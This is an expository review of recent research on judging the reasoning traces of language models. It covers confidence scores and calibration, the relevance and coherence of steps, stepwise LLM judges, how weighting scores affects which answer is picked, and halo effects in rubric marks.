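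Repetition causes Phi-4-Reasoning's decline. In one problem, Frank finishes a 249-page book in three days, and the model has to find how many pages he reads a day. It divides 249 by 3, gets 83, and then repeats its final answer for about 8,600 characters. A repeated phrase is very easy to predict, so it raises confidence. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, ten with probability 0.4 and the rest with 0.95. The lowest tenth averages 0.4. If the model then adds 900 repeated tokens with probability 0.99, the lowest tenth consists of 100 tokens, 90 of which have probability 0.95, and the average rises to about 0.9 even though the reasoning hasn't changed.

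Kang and colleagues similarly noticed that perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores.

Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces are not necessarily unsound. The arithmetic about Frank's book is right, and that trace's low marks (2 for faithfulness, 1 for utility and 1 for coherence) are mostly due to repetition. The model's most confident tenth of traces also reached the right answer 79.3% of the time, the highest figure of the nine. But another published example does show a failure of reasoning. On a physics problem, the model names the correct option without deriving it and then repeats itself.

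#### Picking by confidence

Pathak and colleagues also measured how picking the most confident response to each question affects reasoning quality. For 50 questions per model and benchmark, they compared the grade of the most confident reasoning trace with that of another trace chosen at random. Picking by confidence raised the average grade in four models and lowered it in five. The effects ranged from +7.6 points out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to −13.4 for Phi-4-Reasoning and averaged −2.6.

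The Filtered Reasoning Score predicted this change with a correlation of 0.49 over the 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy (−0.13) and the average grade of all traces (0.01) did not predict it. Some of the score's correlation arises because both the score and the change depend on grades given to the most confident traces. Using the same judge for both also raised the correlation, which fell to 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the outcome instead. That is still clearly above zero, so the score could be a useful check before deploying a system that selects by confidence, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

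#### When wrong traces are the confident ones

In an appendix, Pathak and colleagues report how far the average confidence of right traces exceeds that of wrong ones, relative to the spread within each group. This ratio is negative in 24 of the 54 combinations, meaning wrong traces were more confident on average. It is negative on all six benchmarks for Phi-4 and Gemma-7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose confidence is otherwise the most informative, has a negative ratio on GPQA.

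These ratios are so large that they are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has ratios of about 6 or more on five benchmarks. With ratios that large, right and wrong traces would hardly overlap in confidence, and the most confident tenth of its traces should be almost entirely right on those five. But that tenth averages only 77.1% accuracy across all six benchmarks.

Simpler figures also show the reversal for some models. Gemma-7B was right in 27.9% of all traces but only 15.1% of its most confident tenth, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 49.8%. Phi-4's accuracy barely changed. All of these comparisons pool traces from different questions, so confidence could still help identify right answers among traces for the same question.

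#### Limits of the study

The largest of the nine models has 14 billion parameters, and none is close to the current frontier. The results therefore show that confidence does not always match reasoning quality, but not how often the two differ in the strongest models. The judge had the reference answer, so part of the apparent link between confidence and good reasoning may be a link between confidence and right answers. The choice of confidence measure matters less, since the models' rankings hardly changed with mean log-probability (rank correlation 0.98) and stayed similar with agreement among samples (0.80).

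Pathak and colleagues also observe that the models whose quality rose with confidence had all gone through reinforcement learning, while those whose quality fell had not. They treat this as only suggestive because the models also differ in architecture, size and training data. The grouping is also debatable, because DeepSeek produced its two distilled models by training smaller models to imitate the traces of a larger one, and only the larger one went through reinforcement learning. A proper test would measure one model before and after reinforcement learning.

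### Confidence stated in words

Some models use hardly any of the scale when they state their confidence as a number. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. The stated numbers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The entropy of the same model's token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, reached 0.701. The token probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the stated numbers left out.

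In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. Qwen3-14B's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.18 on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time, and 0.66 on the harder SimpleQA, where it was right only 6.6% of the time and clearly overconfident. Xi and colleagues argue that stated confidence reflects how willing the model is to commit to an answer. They cite Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than whether the answer is right.

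A model's stated confidence can also match its reasoning trace but be a poor guide to correctness. When asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, Qwen3-14B wrote that it thought the answer was York, that it wasn't 100% sure, and that its confidence was around 85%. It then answered York, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow, even though the number matches the hedged wording. A confidence of 66 would have matched that wording equally well, so the wording only loosely limits what the number can be.

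To find a better source for the number, Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before the model answers. On TriviaQA the probe's calibration error was 0.015. They used the probe to correct the model's own traces. In the York example, they replaced 85 with 66 both in the reasoning and at the end, and left the rest of the text unchanged. A second language model rated how well the tone of each trace fitted its new number, and the researchers kept only traces with the top rating. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the corrected traces. Calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other question sets.

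Calibration training doesn't always transfer this well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for a version of a different training method that averages stated confidence over the responses that agree with the majority answer. Calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in training and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds, where it remained higher.

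Better calibration also didn't give Xi and colleagues a good way to choose between responses. Given a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher with probability 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. Picking the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. Training the model to state the same confidence for every response to a question gave slightly better calibration on new question sets (an error of 0.099). The model mainly learned to report how likely it was to answer the question correctly, rather than whether a particular trace was sound.

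## Do relevant and coherent steps lead to right answers?

Relevance and coherence, unlike confidence, depend on what the steps mean, so a person or another model has to judge them. Do and colleagues first collected human labels for each step and compared the labels with the final answers. They then tested whether language models could do the labelling.

### Labelling every step by hand

Do and colleagues drew 100 solutions from each of two existing datasets of mathematics problems solved by language models. One dataset uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the other uses the harder MATH problems. In each sample, half the solutions had sound reasoning and half had an error. Six specialists in mathematics education, three per dataset, marked each step as relevant or not and as coherent or not. The labelled sets are called MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH.

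An invented solution to the baker's problem shows how the labels can differ:

| Step | Correct? | Relevant? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker fills 6 boxes with 4 rolls each, so 6 × 4 = 25. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half of 25 is 12.5. | Yes | No | Yes |
| 24 − 9 = 15, so 15 rolls remain. | Yes | Yes | No |

Halving 25 follows from the step before but doesn't help solve the problem. The last step has the right arithmetic, but it uses 24 instead of the 25 reached earlier. Do and colleagues count a solution as relevant or coherent only if all its steps are, so this one is neither, even though its answer is right.

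The correctness labels for the GSM8K solutions come from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-GSM8K*. They counted every solution with a wrong answer as incorrect and had annotators read the reasoning of the rest. In one example, somebody buys five phones at $700 each and pays with $4,000. The solution gives the right change, $500, but writes the subtraction backwards, as 3500 − 4000 = 500.

### Flawed solutions that still reach the answer

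Most of the sound solutions were relevant and coherent throughout, but so were many of the flawed ones. Do and colleagues therefore counted how many of the flawed solutions in MRa-GSM8K still reached the right answer. When every step was relevant and coherent, 52% did, compared with 24% when at least one step failed either criterion. They couldn't use MRa-MATH for this comparison because every solution in its source dataset has a right answer.

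The result rests on about 50 solutions. If the two groups were the same size, the percentages would correspond to 13 of 25 and 6 of 25. A gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the groups didn't really differ. All the solutions came from one small model, MetaMath-7B. Zeng and colleagues chose settings that made it get about half the answers wrong, so that there would be subtle mistakes to find.

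Even if the gap is real, it is an association and doesn't show that relevant and coherent steps lead to right answers. The severity of the mistakes could explain both the labels and the outcome. A solution with two small slips that cancel can stay relevant and coherent and still reach the right answer, while one that misreads the question will probably fail on both criteria and get the wrong answer. The difficulty of the question could also affect both. The annotators may also have been more lenient with steps that led to the right answer, which they could easily work out for a grade-school problem.

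The percentages also leave out solutions that reached the right answer and in which no annotator found a fault, so they don't show how often relevant and coherent reasoning is right in general.

Do and colleagues also averaged the step labels instead of failing a whole solution for one bad step. When the answer was right, nearly all steps were relevant and coherent, while the share of correct steps varied more. When the answer was wrong, relevance and coherence were still higher on average than correctness. Some of these solutions were sound until a late mistake, while others went wrong early. An irrelevant or incoherent step therefore suggests that the answer may be wrong, but having no such steps is only weak evidence that it is right.

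### Which steps change the outcome?

To find out whether a step makes the right answer more likely, one can cut the trace just before and just after it, have the model write many new endings from both points, and compare the results. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this with 50 endings per step for small Qwen3 models, mainly on mathematics. They call the difference the step's advantage:

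advantage = P(answer | trace including the step) − P(answer | trace before the step).

Here, "the answer" means the one the original trace reached, which is the right answer when the trace ended correctly. In one geometry problem, two sentences that look equally relevant had different effects on the model's chance of reaching the right answer. The chance didn't change when the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94% when the model later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A.

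Few steps have a large effect. For Qwen3-1.7B without its extended thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1. Most relevant and coherent steps must therefore have had little measurable effect. Even a necessary step may not improve a model's chances. The baker's problem requires working out that 6 × 4 = 24, but writing this down doesn't help if the model was almost certain to work it out anyway.

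Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. The models did poorly, so the researchers trained specialised versions. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random ranking scores about 0.02 on this measure, and noise in the labels limited the highest achievable score to roughly 0.5 to 0.65. The trained versions scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a right one. This may be partly because wrong answers often first appear in the final step, which is easy to spot.

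The same experiment supports the view that difficulty explains much of the link between relevant, coherent steps and right answers. Du and colleagues found that the share of responses likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 25% to 39% between the 1.7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, and from 24% to 61% when they switched on the smallest model's thinking mode. These increases account for most of the improvement in accuracy. A model that can already solve a problem when it starts writing may well produce relevant, coherent steps and a right answer without the steps causing the answer to be right.

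### Judging a step without hindsight

Human labels are too expensive for most uses, so Do and colleagues also had LLM judges mark the steps. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), hides later steps and the final answer from the judge. When the judge marks "6 × 4 = 25" in the table above, its input doesn't include the final answer, 15. A judge that reads the whole trace, as DRM's coherence scorer does, might overlook the mistake because the answer is right.

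Do and colleagues compared CaSE with whole-trace grading, using seven judges from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most steps are fine. If 90% of steps are relevant, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate. The table therefore shows macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies good steps and bad steps, and gives the mean across the seven judges. In the 90% example, the judge that approves everything would get a macro-F1 of 0.47.

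| Criterion | MRa-GSM8K, whole trace | MRa-GSM8K, CaSE | MRa-MATH, whole trace | MRa-MATH, CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

CaSE was designed to judge relevance and coherence, but it helps most with correctness. The gains on relevance and coherence are about 0.03, and half of that is due to Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest judge. Averaged over all three criteria, Phi-3.5-mini improved from 0.48 to 0.61 on MRa-GSM8K and from 0.44 to 0.64 on MRa-MATH. GPT-4o improved by only 0.02 and 0.01, and two judges with 32 billion parameters did very slightly worse with CaSE on MRa-MATH.

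Relevance and coherence also remain hard to judge on more difficult problems. With CaSE, GPT-4o scored 0.77 at judging coherence on MRa-GSM8K but 0.70 on MRa-MATH, the harder set, although it scored higher at judging correctness on MRa-MATH.

Do and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of hindsight. But marking one step at a time might also help by focusing the judge on that step, even if the later steps were visible. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of hindsight more cleanly, using AI agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a reported problem. The researchers kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only whether the later steps were visible. When they were, the judge's verdict moved to a later point in 59 of 70 episodes. The average shift was about half the length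 of the trace.

This is good evidence that later steps influence a judge, but not that the judge is more accurate without them. He and colleagues had no reliable record of which step mattered. They tried to measure the effects of 190 steps by rerunning the agent eight times from each point, but they could not distinguish any of the effects from chance after correcting for the number of tests.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) gave three LLM judges mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. When the judges saw one step and those before it, they wrongly objected to 10% to 30% of the steps. When they were asked to find an error in a whole solution, they wrongly reported one 40% to 55% of the time. The higher rate is weak evidence against whole-trace grading, because a whole solution offers many more chances for a false alarm. The median solution had 13 steps,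 and a judge with an independent 10% chance of objecting to each good step would find fault with about 75% of such solutions.

CaSE's restriction also has a drawback. A judge that can't see later steps may mark a step as irrelevant when it only becomes useful later, such as one that defines a quantity used five steps later in the solution.

A judge may approve of a step because it sounds connected to the one before, whichever steps it sees. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to counter this by splitting a trace, having a model write a rival ending with a deliberate error, and asking the judge which ending is better. In one example, a right triangle has its right angle at E, sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7, and the task is to find DE. The original ending uses Pythagoras to get √51, while the rival wrongly treats DE as the hypotenuse and gets 10. The score for the steps is the share of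 comparisons in which the judge prefers the original ending.

Sun and colleagues multiply this share by the judge's confidence that the trace leads to the right answer. A trace that wins 80% of comparisons and has a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72. Choosing traces by the product improved accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions. But because the product includes the judge's opinion of the answer, the improvement doesn't show that coherent steps alone can identify right answers.

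### Asking for relevance and coherence, and training on them

If relevant and coherent steps help a model reach right answers, then encouraging such steps should raise accuracy. Do and colleagues tested this by adding definitions of both criteria to the prompts of two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and telling the models to satisfy both at every step. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose by 1.1 percentage points on average. Each model attempted the 30 problems of each competition three times, so the gain is about four more right answers in 360 attempts, which could easily be chance.

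They also used CaSE to check whether the reasoning itself had improved. On AIME 2024, the share of DeepSeek's traces that were relevant throughout rose from 60% to 77%, and the share that were coherent throughout rose from 60% to 67%. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, while both shares fell from 90% to 87%, a difference of one trace each. Before the prompt was changed, 27 of QwQ-32B's 30 traces were coherent throughout but only 21 answers were right, so at least six traces passed the coherence check but ended in a wrong answer.

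The results are more promising for selecting training data. The baseline was s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions that other researchers had picked for difficulty, diversity and quality from a pool of 159,000. From the same pool, Do and colleagues selected 1,000 solutions in which CaSE rated every step relevant and coherent. They then trained models of three sizes on each set. The table gives percentages for s1K first, then for the CaSE selection.

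| Model size (parameters) | Right answers | Coherent throughout | Relevant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.7 → 18.9 | 30.0 → 36.7 | 36.7 → 42.2 |
| 8 billion | 18.9 → 24.4 | 40.0 → 41.1 | 47.8 → 45.6 |
| 32 billion | 30.0 → 36.7 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 46.7 → 60.0 |

The percentages fit a test of 90 responses per model, such as three attempts at 30 problems. If so, the accuracy gains are two, five and six more right answers. The benefit is probably real, because accuracy rose in all three cases and the CaSE selection also beat s1K and a random selection on MATH and GPQA. In a separate test, Do and colleagues removed low-rated steps from a newer version of s1K instead of choosing whole solutions, which also helped, but less.

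It is less clear that relevance and coherence are the reason. Requiring every step to pass favours short solutions, because they have fewer steps that could fail, and probably also favours solutions with right answers. A comparison with a training set matched for length and correctness would separate these explanations. The higher coherence and relevance scores after training are also partly expected, because CaSE both selected the training data and graded the results.

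### Coherence as the absence of contradiction

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, define coherence much more narrowly. They split a response into sentences and give each neighbouring pair to a small language-inference model, which labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The coherence score is one minus the share of pairs labelled as contradictions, averaged over responses. A response with five sentences has four neighbouring pairs, so one contradiction gives it a score of 0.75.

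The researchers tested seven models on four benchmarks covering arithmetic, academic subjects, commonsense questions and problems the researchers supplied themselves. Over the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, coherence had a correlation of −0.083 with accuracy. The confidence interval runs from −0.44 to 0.29, so a modest relationship in either direction remains possible. Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence (0.759) and the second-highest accuracy (71.9%).

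The lack of a positive relationship doesn't seem to be due to differences between the benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the published scores give correlations across the seven models of about 0.05 on GSM8K, −0.08 on the researchers' own problems, −0.45 on academic subjects and −0.61 on commonsense questions. With only seven models, none of these is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The lack of a relationship may have more to do with how the score works than with coherence itself. "6 × 4 = 25" and "25 − 9 = 15" are both false, but they don't contradict each other, so the lucky baker could get a perfect score. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that the score detects only local contradictions, so it would miss one between the first and last sentences of a long trace. A model that writes "that can't be right" and corrects itself may lose marks for a useful step. A response of one sentence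 automatically gets 1.0, which could favour models that barely explain their answers. Şenol and colleagues also cite earlier work in which methods like this one had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

Their comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show whether the more coherent of two responses to the same question is more often right. They sampled three responses to every question but scored only one of them for coherence. Scoring the other two would test this directly.

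## How much does the weighting of the dimensions change the answer that is chosen?

DRM adds three normalised scores, weighting confidence at 0.1, relevance at 0.2 and coherence at 0.7. To test whether the total identifies correct answers, Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models with about 8 billion parameters and kept the response with the highest total for each question. They repeated the selection with each dimension alone and with equal weights. For two of the three models, accuracy depended heavily on whether the coherence score was included but only slightly on the exact weights.

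### Accuracy under different weights

The task in RewardBench 2 is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The table gives the percentage of selected responses that were right. "Tuned" means the 0.1/0.2/0.7 weights.

| Selection by | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.17 | 63.46 | 84.87 |
| Confidence | 65.44 | 63.10 | 83.20 |
| Relevance | 72.32 | 66.76 | 85.10 |
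| Coherence | 78.55 | 76.35 | 85.54 |
| Equal weights | 77.45 | 75.11 | 85.01 |
| Tuned weights | 78.57 | 76.16 | 85.65 |

For HotpotQA with retrieved documents, Wang and colleagues also searched for each model's best weights. The last row lists these weights in the order confidence, relevance, coherence.

| Selection by | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.31 | 43.09 | 63.61 |
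| Confidence | 52.42 | 49.77 | 63.37 |
| Relevance | 54.56 | 47.90 | 64.36 |
| Coherence | 61.36 | 55.58 | 64.31 |
| Equal weights | 61.33 | 55.49 | 64.55 |
| Tuned weights | 61.70 | 55.58 | 64.39 |
| Best weights found | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |

Coherence alone gives nearly all of the improvement over random picks. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2, it beats random picks by 11.38 points, and the tuned weights beat them by 11.40. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the tuned weights score between 0.19 points lower and 0.34 points higher than coherence alone, and 0.06 points higher on average. The tables have no error bars, but differences this small could easily be chance. If the two methods' choices differed in correctness on 100 of 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about half a point.

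Equal weights lowered the accuracy of the two Llama-based models by about a point on RewardBench 2 and by less than half a point on HotpotQA, compared with the tuned weights. The confidence score probably explains this difference. On RewardBench 2, picking by confidence alone was worse than picking at random for all three models, so raising its weight from 0.1 to a third is likely to reduce accuracy. On HotpotQA, picking by confidence alone raised the accuracy of the two Llama-based models by about 7 points. One possible reason is that short answers tend to get higher confidence scores, which makes no difference on RewardBench 2, where the answers are single digits. Outside mathematics, Wang and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so on HotpotQA "Paris" is more likely to be marked right than "the city of Paris".

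For Qwen3-8B, the tuned weights add only 0.78 points on each dataset, against 11 to 16 points for the other models. Its responses to a question may mostly agree, which leaves little to select from, or the scorers may be unable to tell its good traces from its bad ones. The accuracy of a perfect selector would separate these explanations, but the tables don't include it. The coherence scorer is also itself a model of which replies people prefer, so on RewardBench 2 it may mainly help models that are worse at this task than it is.

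#### Are the dimensions complementary?

In these tables, combining the dimensions doesn't beat the best single dimension by more than chance, so the results don't show that the dimensions complement each other in selecting answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dimensions capture complementary aspects of reasoning quality because confidence alone lowers accuracy on RewardBench 2 while the combination raises it, but coherence alone raises it by about as much. Their training experiments, in which a model learns from one dimension at a time, are separate evidence.

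The best weights on HotpotQA are hard to interpret. For Qwen3-8B, they give 0.7 to confidence and nothing to coherence, although confidence alone did slightly worse than random. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they leave out confidence, although confidence alone beat relevance alone by almost two points. These weights could be real optima, because a score that is useless by itself can still help in combination. Wang and colleagues suggest that each dimension's contribution may vary with the model's architecture.

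It seems more likely that many combinations do about equally well and chance decides which one comes first. All the reported weights are multiples of 0.1, and a grid with that spacing has 66 combinations that add up to 1. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the accuracies in the table differ by at most 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues say that the fixed weights perform close to each model's optimum, which fits this explanation. A simple check would be to split the questions in half, search for the best weights on each half, and see whether the results match.

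### When the weights decide

Weights can still change which response wins. Suppose a model writes three responses to a question, with these normalised scores:

| Response | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | Total, equal weights | Total, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| C | −1.22 | −1.22 | 1.22 | −0.41 | 0.49 |

Answer A scores highest on confidence alone, B with equal weights and C with the tuned weights. If confidence has half the weight of relevance, as in DRM, C scores highest only when the weight of coherence is above 0.625.

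The weights change which response is chosen in this example because the scores disagree strongly. A has the highest confidence and the lowest coherence, and C has the reverse. If all three scores ranked the responses in the same order, every choice of weights would pick the same one.

### Why different weights often give similar totals

The effect of agreement between the scores can be calculated exactly. Suppose that each score has a variance of 1, that every pair of scores has the same correlation r, and that the weights w add up to 1. The variance of the total is the sum of the squared weights plus r times the sum of the products of different weights. Since the weights add up to 1, those products add up to 1 − Σw², so

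variance of the total = Σw² + r(1 − Σw²).

For equal weights, Σw² is 1/3 and the variance is (1 + 2r)/3. For the tuned weights, Σw² is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.54 and the variance is 0.54 + 0.46r.

The correlation also requires the covariance of the two totals. Each score has a covariance of 1 + 2r with the sum of all three scores, so it has a covariance of (1 + 2r)/3 with the equally weighted total. The tuned total is a weighted average of the scores, so its covariance with the equal total is (1 + 2r)/3 too. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

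correlation of the totals = √[ ((1 + 2r)/3) / (0.54 + 0.46r) ].

This is 0.79 when r is 0, 0.93 when r is 0.5 and 0.99 when r is 0.9. The totals are therefore fairly similar even if the scores are uncorrelated, and almost identical if they are closely correlated.

For normally distributed scores, the correlation also determines how much the tuned total falls when a response is selected with equal weights instead of tuned ones. Among 20 responses, the highest tuned total is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The response with the highest equally weighted total has a tuned total that is on average 1.47 standard deviations above the mean when r is 0, 1.74 when r is 0.5 and 1.85 when r is 0.9.

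A similar calculation shows why DRM's tuned weights perform so much like coherence alone. Coherence has a weight of 0.7, so it mostly determines the ranking. The correlation between the tuned total and the coherence score is 0.95 when r is 0 and 0.97 when r is 0.5.

#### An old result about equal weights

Howard Wainer, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), and Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that equal weights often predict about as well as weights fitted to data. Equal weights avoid the error that comes from fitting weights to chance patterns in a sample. The argument requires that the predictors are on comparable scales and that a higher value of each one goes with a better outcome.

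DRM's normalisation puts the scores on a common scale, but it is less certain that higher scores mean better answers. On HotpotQA, they do for all three scores with the two Llama-based models, and equal weights do almost as well as tuned ones. On RewardBench 2, higher confidence goes with worse answers, and equal weights do worse. These results fit Wainer's and Dawes's arguments. They also suggest that deciding whether to include a score deserves more care than tuning its weight.

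#### How correlated are DRM's scores?

The selection tables allow a rough estimate of the average correlation between the three scores, which they don't report. If a score's selection gain is proportional to its correlation with correctness, the gain from equal weights should be the sum of the three separate gains divided by √(3 + 6r), where r is the average pairwise correlation. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the separate gains of 7.11, 9.25 and 16.05 points add up to 32.41. Equal weights gained 16.02 points, so the divisor is about 2.02 and r is about 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.12 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on HotpotQA, and −0.15 and −0.19 for the two models on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-8B's gains are too small to use.

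These figures are only a rough guide because the proportionality is approximate. If they are roughly right, DRM's three scores measure quite different things, and the equally weighted and tuned totals correlate at only about 0.7 to 0.85. The two sets of weights would then often pick different responses, though their picks are right about equally often.

The estimate also supports complementarity better than the comparison that Wang and colleagues cite. If confidence and relevance were pure noise, giving them two thirds of the weight, as equal weighting does, would cut Llama-3.1-8B's gain on HotpotQA from 16 points to about 9. The gain fell by only 0.03 points, so the two scores must contain information about correctness. They seem able to replace much of what the coherence score contributes, even though they add little when coherence already has most of the weight.

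#### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Two sets of weights can have similar accuracy and still lead to different answers. Suppose they select different responses to 30% of the questions, and each of those responses independently has an 80% chance of being right. Exactly one of the two responses is then right on 32% of these questions, or just under 10% of all questions. Each set gives the right answer in about half of those cases, so their overall accuracy is about the same.

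Wang and colleagues' tables report only accuracy, so the share of answers that changed with the weights could be as low as about one percent or much higher. That share matters to somebody who relies on the answer to one particular question, though a developer who cares only about average accuracy can ignore it.

### Rubric marks that move together

The marks that LLM judges give on different dimensions can be far more closely correlated than DRM's scores seem to be. In Pathak and colleagues' study of nine models, the marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, but only 0.35 to 0.61 with factuality. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all four marks (a correlation of 0.994), while ranking them by factuality alone gave a less similar order (0.861).

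Pathak and colleagues also left out one mark at a time and recalculated their results. With all the marks included, among pairs of models whose accuracy differed by at most 3 points, the average gap in reasoning score was 7.4 times the average gap in accuracy. Leaving out one of the three correlated marks gave a ratio of 6.5 to 7.5, and leaving out factuality raised it to 9.5. They attribute the increase to the models having similar factuality scores, because factual errors are rare on their mostly arithmetic benchmarks.

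Shifting weight among faithfulness, utility and coherence would hardly matter, because their marks are correlated. The balance between those three and factuality could matter a lot. An equal average of the four marks by default gives three quarters of the weight to what is nearly a single quality. On a problem about how long three wolves howl, Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer but then repeated itself, and the judge gave its trace 2 for faithfulness, utility and coherence and 5 for factuality. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average is 0.44. A hypothetical trace with 4 for each of the three correlated marks and 2 for factuality would rank higher, with 0.63. If the three correlated marks counted as one, the wolf trace would rank higher instead, with 0.63 against 0.50.

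With a stronger judge, the marks on different dimensions were even more alike. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how typos, extra spaces and other harmless changes to a question affect a model's performance. It used GPT-5 Thinking to grade Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces from 0 to 100 on logical coherence, completeness of the steps, clarity, and how well the reasoning justifies the answer, and to give an overall mark. All the correlations between marks were at least 0.9, and those between the overall mark and the others were at least 0.94, so the researchers used only the overall mark. That mark fell by two to three points when the question contained such changes, and it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones on every benchmark. Because the marks were so similar, no reasonable choice of weights would have changed those findings.

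### Good all round, or one overall impression?

Closely correlated scores may mean that traces tend to be good or bad on every dimension, depending on whether the model understood the problem. They may also mean that the judge's overall impression of a trace influences every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since the 1920s.

In both studies, a halo effect could have led the judge to mark a trace down on every dimension because its conclusion was wrong. The marks would then be correlated even if the reasoning had only one fault. The judge gave all its marks in a single reply, and its prompt contained the reference answer. Romanou and colleagues removed the final answer from each trace and told the judge to ignore whether that answer was right, but a trace often reveals its conclusion earlier.

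The rubrics also overlap. Pathak and colleagues' judge must deduct marks for unjustified leaps under faithfulness and for missing connecting logic under coherence, so one gap in an argument can count as both. Repetition counts against utility in the rubrics, but in practice the judge also penalised it under faithfulness and coherence.

Pathak and colleagues computed their correlations across 54 combinations of model and benchmark. Gemma-7B's traces were poor in most respects and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's were good in most, which is enough to make almost any two marks correlate across models. But selection depends on whether the marks agree about several responses to the same question. The correlation within a question could be much lower, and it would be easy to measure with 16 traces per problem.

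#### Testing for a halo

The most direct test is Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which 12 language models graded 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The raw correlations between the marks were 0.48 to 0.79. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so Sunkavalli doesn't count these correlations as evidence of a halo effect, where a judge's overall impression of an essay influences every mark. The study therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from essay quality, judge strictness and competency difficulty, and measured the correlation between the parts of the marks that the model didn't explain. The average was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

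Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved this leftover correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six of the cheaper judges. It fell for five of the six. At least part of the correlation therefore comes from giving all the marks at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one request per criterion for its main results for this reason. The judges were marking essays, though, and might behave differently with reasoning traces such as a mathematical argument.

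Human raters also show the effect. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared 11 judges with two trained raters for each set. No judge had a higher leftover correlation than the more halo-prone of the two raters. But the comparison is fragile, because the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the language models. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges or people have the larger halo.

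*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges with small edits that each change one property of a text. People confirmed which way each edit should move the verdict. Seven judges scored 0.945 for staying steady when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the property changed. They usually detected edits that widened a claim to cover more situations, and largely missed edits that made a claim more certain. A judge that doesn't detect a change in one property can hardly mark that property separately, so a high correlation between marks may sometimes reflect insensitivity as much as a halo effect.

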